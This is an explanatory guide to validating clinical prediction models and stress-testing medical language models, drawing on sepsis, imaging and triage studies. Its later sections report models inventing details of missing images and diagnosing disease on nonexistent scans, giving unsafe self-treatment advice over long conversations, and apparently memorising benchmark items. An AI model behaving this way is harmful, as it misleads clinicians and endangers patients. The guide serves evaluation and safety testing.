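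*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurement procedures differ, and both change over time. The X-ray study has examples of the first two. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, many of them too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network could identify which of the two an image came from every time. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

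Labels can also differ between datasets. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Part of a drop in measured accuracy can therefore come from the labels rather than the component. A component can also look better on external data if someone has selected clear examples and labelled them carefully.

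*Data leakage* makes the original test too easy by giving the model information that it would not have in real use. This happens if X-rays of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Zech and colleagues prevented this at the two hospitals that supplied patient identifiers. Leakage also happens if one of the model's inputs is a consequence of the diagnosis. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

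### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Physician's Weekly (2021) reported that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. So of every 1,000 patients, about 70 had sepsis and 180 triggered an alert. Only about 23 patients were in both groups, so roughly one alert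 in eight was correct.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides had defined sepsis and when it starts differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Dutta and colleagues cite another hospital study that also used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version, at the top of Epic's range. Hospitals assign these codes after the fact, and the codes don't record the hour sepsis began, so a study that relies on them alone can't establish whether an alert came early enough to help.

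Late alerts were a serious weakness of the Epic sepsis model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Sensitivity was 41.5% when an alert at any time during the visit counted as a success, but 14.7% when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert. In half of the septic patients who triggered an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

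An alert can also come before the formal start of sepsis but after a doctor has begun treating it. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and others that counted only the scores produced before treatment. The AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from what doctors had already done.

### Version 2 at four health systems

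Epic released a new version of its model in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A builder who reads a claim about the accuracy of "the Epic model" should therefore check which version it refers to.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of septic encounters.

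| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Epic's figure was roughly right this time, though it slightly understated performance at two of the four systems. Version 2 also did better than version 1 everywhere. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%.

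But a hospital could not have chosen an alert threshold from the AUROC. The threshold that caught 60% of septic encounters ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, even though each had retrained the model on its own data. Michigan missed 40% of septic encounters at its threshold of 14 and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. The AUROC is also a poor guide to the share of flags that are correct (the PPV). MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

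At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and missed 16. It also raised false alarms on 163 (17%) of the other 959. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model had the same sensitivity but raised only about 40 false alarms per 1,000 encounters. A team that used the Cleveland results to plan staffing in Michigan would have had about four times as many false alarms as it expected.

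These figures leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count, since they had no usable score. These patients made up 30.1% of all septic encounters at Michigan. Including them raises the number of septic encounters from 41 to about 59. The model still flagged only 25, so its sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. The same calculation gives 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth.

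A flag for these patients would often have added little, because it could have come at most an hour before the sepsis, while staff were already assessing a new arrival. The study also counted only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so doctors probably suspected an infection in many of the early cases without the model. The 42% is the right figure for a hospital that expects the model to catch sepsis on arrival, but a hospital that wants earlier warning on its wards can give more weight to the 60%.

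Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that is present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases and 39% of Michigan's. The model had a higher AUROC at Emory, meaning it ranked patients by risk more accurately, but it gave staff much less warning there.

The model was already sending alerts to staff during the study, which could have distorted the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, making the prediction appear correct. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change when version 2 was introduced and staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. A silent trial avoids the problem because staff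 never see the scores.

### What a silent trial found about definitions and timing

Dutta and colleagues ran such a trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They retrained version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters, left it unchanged from March to August 2024 and stored its scores for 198,494 new encounters. They evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The PPVs and warning times below are for low thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

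| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The patients and scores are the same in every row, so only the definition can explain the differences. A vendor could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85, and both would be correct. The model was trained on cases that met Sepsis-3, which helps explain why its PPV was highest under that definition. A builder should choose the definition that best matches the intended response. If a flag leads to antibiotics, for example, the definition should count patients who needed antibiotics.

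The choice of patients matters as much. Sixty-eight per cent of the encounters were with emergency patients who went home, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis. The model can easily rank these patients below seriously ill ones, which raises the overall AUROC. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. A hospital that plans to use the model on admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

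Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis therefore holds only if a lactate order does not count as recognition. At the four health systems, a stricter comparison that used the earliest of the three orders as the cutoff lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 2 therefore seems to add some information that doctors had not yet acted on, though how much depends on the hospital and the method.

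### Scoring each patient or each prediction

The sepsis model produces a score every 15 minutes, or 192 scores in a two-day stay. A study can judge the stay as a whole or each score separately, and the results can differ greatly.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving, and the model's score exceeds the threshold only once, in the second hour. The per-patient method used at the four health systems counts this as a detected case with 38 hours of warning. If a flag instead counts as correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, that flag is a false alarm, and the 32 low scores in the last eight hours before sepsis are all misses. A nurse who responded to the flag would have found nothing wrong, and no later flag would have alerted her when the patient got worse.

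*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the model per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston where it was running silently without local retraining. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one when scored per patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when scored per prediction.

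They argue that per-patient scoring is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, their version used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms, although ward staff can't know in advance when those eight hours will be. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the entire stay, but these stays were much shorter (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which left less time for a false alarm.

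The 0.62 may be unusually low. Mass General Brigham got a per-prediction AUROC of 0.84, also for sepsis within eight hours, but it had retrained the model locally. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. At their hospitals, both sepsis and high scores were most common soon after arrival. When a study pools all the hours, scoring early hours above late ones can raise the model's AUROC, even if its scores don't show which of two newly arrived patients is in danger.

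Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. A builder therefore has to test the mute setting too.

Whether to use per-patient or per-prediction results depends on how staff will use the flags. If a flag puts the patient on a list that a nurse reviews once during the stay, per-patient results are a reasonable guide to the workload. If each high score interrupts a doctor, the builder needs the per-prediction results. At Michigan, staff would have had to handle about 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

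### A model that kept its accuracy at a second hospital

Some models transfer well to a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of a model that predicts delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older hospital patients. Its developers trained it at Mount Sinai Hospital, partly on the text of clinical notes, and then ran it at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. The AUROC fell from 0.94 at the first hospital to 0.91 at the second, while the PPV rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. The Morningside patients were about three years older and had different rates of dementia and surgery, so this was a real test of the model on a different population.

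This was still a fairly easy test, because both hospitals belong to the same health system and may share software and note-writing practices. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes another delirium model, for older patients in intensive care, whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset.

The Morningside test was also live, and after launch the share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. An earlier paper from Mount Sinai, *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, explains that staff there used the model to focus repeated screening on high-risk patients. Finding more delirium may be good for patients, but it complicates measuring accuracy. If staff look harder at flagged patients, they will find more cases among them, while cases among unflagged patients may never enter the records.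 Sensitivity and PPV would then both look better than they are. Screening every patient the same way during a silent trial would remove this bias.

### Can external validation be replaced by local tests?

Youssef and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. Researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, so a good result shows only that the model worked at the hospital where the data were collected, during that period. Many models also depend on how a hospital delivers care, including which tests its doctors order and when. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care differs so much between the three.

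They propose *recurring local validation* instead. Each hospital would test the model on its own past data, run it silently on new patients, and repeat the test regularly after launch. The shorter published version of their argument, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that staff at different hospitals respond differently to the same recommendation, which only a local test can account for.

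Youssef and colleagues argue that good results in a very similar population are not enough to justify using a model at once, because nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are. Two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may also have different equipment and procedures. The sepsis results support their argument. Michigan and Oregon are both large academic hospitals that take complex cases, yet one needed a threshold of 14 and the other 29.

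Their preprint goes further and suggests that external validation may not be necessary, which is harder to defend. A component can do well in local tests by relying on something specific to that hospital. Suppose a hospital uses one portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients, and the component recognises that scanner's images and rates them as high risk. It will do well in local tests until the hospital replaces the scanner. Zech and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend testing on data from a variety of hospitals to reveal it. External results also let a builder reject a poor component before starting a months-long silent trial, and they matter most for conditions too rare for one hospital to test alone.

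Local retraining has drawbacks. Youssef and colleagues would use data from the silent phase to adjust the model, but the adjusted model is a new one and needs testing on patients whose data were not used to adjust it. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* questions whether health systems can maintain the skills, oversight and data quality that repeated adaptation requires. A small hospital may do better to keep the model unchanged, set its own threshold and test the two together.

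A builder therefore needs results from several outside hospitals to help choose a component, and a local test to establish whether it meets the error limits where it will run.

### A local test, step by step

1. *Write down the use.* State who will see each flag, what they will do and how quickly. Set the limits for misses, false alarms per day and warning time before anyone sees a result.
2. *Define the condition and when it starts.* Have clinicians who can't see the scores check a sample of the labels. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records. Even if every label in such a sample is right, as many as 8% of all the labels could still be wrong, so a larger sample is better.
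3. *Fix the version.* Record the model's version, its settings and any local training. Check that every input arrives from the local records with the right meaning and units.
4. *Test it on stored cases.* Use patients from after the period that supplied any local training data, and choose the threshold on these cases.
5. *Run it silently.* Score every eligible patient, save each score with its time, and hide the scores from everyone involved in care. Continue until the trial has the number of diseased cases that the error limit requires, and include nights and weekends.
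6. *Establish who had the condition.* Apply the same reference standard to flagged and unflagged patients.
7. *Count the results.* Include every eligible patient and treat a missing score as a failure to flag. Report the results in the unit that matches the use, with any muting switched on, and separately for each department and major patient group. Then repeat the count using only the scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected the condition.
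8. *Compare the results with the limits and with current practice.* If the component fails and the builder changes the threshold or retrains the model, test the new arrangement on new patients.
9. *Repeat the test.* Do this on a fixed schedule, and also after any change to the model, the scanners, the laboratory or the record system.

The silent run in step 5 can reveal problems that tests on stored cases miss. For example, a stored record may list a blood result at 9:00 even though it did not reach the system until 10:00. In a test on that record, the component could use the result an hour before it would have had it in practice.

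Step 6 takes the most work when the reference standard requires a person to read each record. The builder can save time by having reviewers read the records of all the flagged patients and a random sample of the others. Suppose the component flags 500 of 10,000 patients, and reviewers find the condition in 100 of them. They then review 950 of the 9,500 unflagged patients, one in ten, and find four missed cases. That suggests about 40 missed cases in total and a sensitivity of 100 ÷ 140, or 71%. Because this estimate is based on only four missed cases, it is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 102 missed cases, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 50% and 90%. If the limit falls inside that range, the reviewers need to read more unflagged records before the builder can decide.

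The length of a silent trial depends mostly on how common the condition is. Mass General Brigham recorded more than 5,000 cases of sepsis in under six months. An emergency department that sees 100 cases of a rarer condition a year would take about seven months to collect the 60 cases needed for a basic local check. When such a department repeats the test each year, it should pool its results with those of other hospitals using the same version, but also keep its own figures separately so that the average does not hide a local fault.

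## Stress tests with altered or difficult inputs

A stress test uses altered or unusually difficult cases to find where a component goes wrong, whereas a silent trial measures how often it is right on the cases a hospital normally sees. The component's answer should stay the same when the builder changes something irrelevant, such as the wording of a note, but should change when the builder alters a decisive finding. If the builder removes the X-ray, the component should report that the X-ray is missing.

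Average accuracy can hide a system's sensitivity to wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four AI systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but made no measurable difference to accuracy. Suppose a system answers one question for each of 100 patients and gets 70 right. If rewording turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 70%, but 16 patients have a different result.

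### Shortcuts in image models

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. A well-known example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers reported models that detected the infection on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out which features they relied on.

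The 408 training X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the models often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these markers between images. Giving an X-ray a marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised its predicted risk, and the reverse swap lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The marker swaps are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they measure how the prediction changes when only the marker is changed.

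External validation can miss a shortcut that works at both the original hospitals and the new ones. The models could recognise a patient's sex at both, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a model could use sex as a clue and still do well on the external test. The models also relied on differences in how patients were positioned, which were present in both datasets.

A builder can check a test set for shortcuts before using it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one property, such as sharpness. If such a model can distinguish positive X-rays from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 dataset but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

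### Hidden subgroups and the hip-fracture audit

A component can also fail on a kind of case that nobody labelled separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups of this kind. It describes three ways to find such subgroups. An expert can list the subtypes and relabel the test cases, someone can look for patterns in the errors, or software can group similar cases.

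In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. On 200 fractures and 200 healthy hips, the model had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. At its chosen threshold, it missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

The researchers first checked groups defined in advance, such as age, sex and type of fracture, and found no clearly abnormal results. A radiologist then examined every error and noticed that several patients had unusual bones. Relabelling the test set revealed six hips with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone. The model was wrong on three of them. The 95% interval for that error rate runs from 12% to 88%, so the estimate is imprecise, but it gives the builder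 a reason to collect more such cases or to have a radiologist read them without an AI result.

The audit also found that the model had missed a fracture whose broken parts were clearly out of place, which a radiologist would consider easy to detect. The AUROC was still at least 0.998 for mild, moderate and severe displacement, because one badly ranked fracture barely affects an average over thousands of pairs.

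On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the AUROC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 95.5% to 75%. Restoring the original sensitivity required lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. As with the sepsis model, good ranking at a new hospital did not mean that the old threshold would work there.

Automatic methods cannot yet replace this manual review of errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing results across recorded attributes cannot reveal a failure caused by something nobody recorded, such as a subtle property of the image signal. Grouping cases by the model's internal features can also miss these failures, because training encourages a network to ignore such technical differences. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) recommends that users and developers share the auditing,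 which makes sense because developers know the model and hospital staff see the unusual patients.

### Repeated runs and replaced answers in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the simplest stress test is to run each case several times. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* ran 54 cases three times each and scored the answers out of 15. GPT-5.1 had a middling average score but the least consistent answers. The standard deviation between its runs on the same case averaged 2.69 points, compared with 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro, the next least consistent model. GPT-5.1's scores on a single case varied by as much as 11 points.

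Other tests change the answer options of exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions where a clinician had confirmed that the new option would be correct. A model with the relevant medical knowledge should still be able to rule out the other options.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, had the smallest drops, from 93% to 84% and from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Part of each drop may be due to the question being harder, since a model has to reject every listed diagnosis instead of recognising one.

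*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options in a test of twelve newer models. Scores fell most for the two MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine, by 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. Some loss is normal, because options make a question easier by narrowing the possibilities. But patients don't come with a list of four possible diagnoses, so the score without options is closer to what a builder needs.

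### Missing and mismatched images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3% without them because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the safer response, so ranking models by their accuracy without the images would penalise it.

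Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They acknowledge that some of the replacements may have been harder to interpret, but the size of the drop suggests that the models often failed to use the new images.

A model may also describe an image that does not exist. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about missing images without telling them the images were missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose nonexistent scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than a normal result or no diagnosis. Its answers included heart attacks and melanomas.

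In practice, this could happen whenever an upload fails and the software around the model does not check for missing inputs. The builder should run this test without telling the model that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to guess without an image, its accuracy fell markedly, so telling the model changes the behaviour being tested.

Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model, based on Qwen 2.5, on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average on the held-out questions. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that a component scores higher than radiologists even if it cannot read images. The builder should ask for scores with and without the images, and treat only the difference between them as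 evidence that the component uses the images.

### False details and long conversations

Clinical notes contain mistakes, and patients repeat things they have heard. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tested four models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT families on health questions with false claims added. In one example, all four correctly classified a favourable post about a vaccine until the researchers added a false claim about its efficacy. In another, three models changed a correct "yes" to "maybe", so a builder who counts only reversed answers would underestimate the effect. Rewriting the text had little effect on average, but in one exam question it changed the names of tests and answers so that they no longer matched.

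Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any detail a model gave about it had to be unsupported, which made invented content easy to recognise. They also graded errors by severity, because an invented treatment protocol can do more harm than an invented citation.

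False details in test inputs should resemble mistakes that occur in practice. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 relied entirely on plausible clinical situations. Most of the others used deliberate deception. Such attacks matter for a public chatbot, but they are a poor guide to errors in a component that only hospital staff can use.

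A component that holds conversations needs to be tested over whole conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 50 conversations per model in which the user said they intended to treat themselves. Physicians judged the first answer unsafe in 18% of conversations for GPT-5.4 and the same share for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the whole conversation, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer in 70% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 56%. The share of conversations with an unsafe answer rose from 14% to 30% for Grok 4.3 and from 28% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

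Accuracy can fall over a conversation for reasons other than its length. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, accuracy fell over successive turns mainly because the follow-up questions were harder. Giving the models perfect earlier answers did not restore accuracy, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o did worse with them. To separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty, a builder can ask the same question once at the start and once after a long exchange.

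### The ChatGPT Health triage test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose advice includes how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published a stress test of it the following month, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The service had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

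Among cases with one correct answer, the service performed worst on the most and least urgent. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours, which was not urgent enough. In 83 of 128 responses for patients who could have stayed at home (65%), it recommended too much care, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

In borderline cases, reassurance from family or friends raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3% to 13%, but 30 of the 32 changed responses were still clinically acceptable.

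The 52% comes from only four case descriptions, which cover an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Sixteen versions of one case provide much less evidence than 16 different patients. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the service made no such error in 128 responses.

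In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the original test because its instructions required a single-letter answer and forbade follow-up questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave the 60 basic case descriptions to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording and the form of the answer while keeping the medical facts the same.

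| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Most of the free-text answers were conditional. For suspected ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The two language models that graded the answers often scored this as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it answered in free text.

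These results make the 52% unusable as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but they do not show that the service is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in their region. The models they did test recommended emergency care for the asthma case without test results in at most a third of runs, whatever the format. Either the models share a weakness or the original label is wrong. A physician who audited the answers disagreed with the label because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

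The criticism of the format also does not explain why the service's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, failed in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to the risk of suicide.

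Other tests have found lower rates of under-triage in newer models, but on different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23, so a confidence cut-off would not have caught them.

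### Why exam scores mislead, and what newer benchmarks measure

The leading models now score so high on medical exams that the results no longer distinguish between them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, with no statistically significant differences between them.

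High scores may also come from training on the test questions, the contamination problem that the FDA raised. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly raised accuracy. *From Small to Large* showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question, which they could partly do. This suggests memorisation, but the options can also reveal the topic of an easy question.

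Even a new exam would leave out much of the work of diagnosis, because its author has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that patients describe sensations indirectly and emphasise irrelevant worries, and that a clinician can question them.

Some newer benchmarks test more of this work. The strict score in *KlinikeBench* (2026) counts a case only if the model makes the correct diagnosis, chooses all the necessary actions and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5 achieved this in 29.4% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%. These scores are low partly because a model must meet all three requirements in the same case. A model that met each requirement 70% of the time, independently, would meet all three only 34% of the time.

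*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) uses health records and includes questions whose correct answer is that the record is ambiguous or lacks the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code both scored 0.738 out of 1 on questions whose answer was "yes". When the information was lacking, Gemini scored 0.725 and Kimi 0.353. A builder who needs a component that recognises missing information could not use the "yes" score to choose between them.

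*MamaBench* (2026) tests whether a model changes its diagnosis when decisive details of a case change. It uses pairs of cases about a mother or child that differ in as few details as possible but have different correct diagnoses. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the original case right and then repeats that diagnosis for the altered one.

Some weaknesses have shrunk in newer models. The reasoning models did better when answer options were replaced, and GPT-6 Astra's strict score on *KlinikeBench* is about three times GPT-4.1's 7.5%. But GPT-5.6 Terra scored 8.4% on the same measure, below the 15.3% of the older GPT-5.1, and Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model sometimes described missing images more often than its predecessor. A builder therefore has to repeat stress tests on the exact version it plans to use.

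### A small test plan

Suppose a language model reads the notes of emergency patients with chest pain and flags those a doctor should see at once. The builder collects the notes of 93 past patients who needed urgent care and 59 who did not, and fixes the following plan before running any tests.

| Test | Inputs | Runs | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes | 93 urgent cases in five versions: unchanged, reworded, reordered, with an irrelevant detail, and with a relative's reassurance | 5 per version, 2,325 in all | At most one case fails |
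| Missing heart tracing | The same 93 cases with the tracing removed but still mentioned | 1 per case, 93 in all | No answer describes the tracing |
| One decisive change | 59 non-urgent cases that a clinician has edited to make them urgent | 5 per case, 295 in all | No case fails |

In the tests with five runs, a case fails if any version goes unflagged in two or more runs. A version that loses its flag half the time would make its case fail 81% of the time, but one that loses its flag in one run out of five would do so only 26% of the time. Catching a one-in-five loss reliably would take more runs and a recalculated rule. A random loss in one run per hundred would make a case fail only about 0.5% of the time, so the builder should also report the total share of missing flags.

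The pass criteria are based on the number of cases rather than runs because repeated runs on one patient are not independent evidence. If one of 93 cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar cases is 5%. A component that fails on 1% of similar cases would pass this test, which allows one failure, 76% of the time. It would pass a 59-case test that allows no failures only 55% of the time.

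A clinician has to check every altered note. A physician reviewed the 60 rewritten cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues and found that eight had changed in urgency or content and needed replacing. At that rate, 93 rewordings would include about 12 faulty ones, enough to make a good component fail the test.

### From hard cases to cases in use

The failure rate in use will differ from the rate on deliberately chosen hard cases. To estimate it, the builder has to reweight the test results by how common each kind of case is in use, as in the earlier example of fixed and portable scanners.

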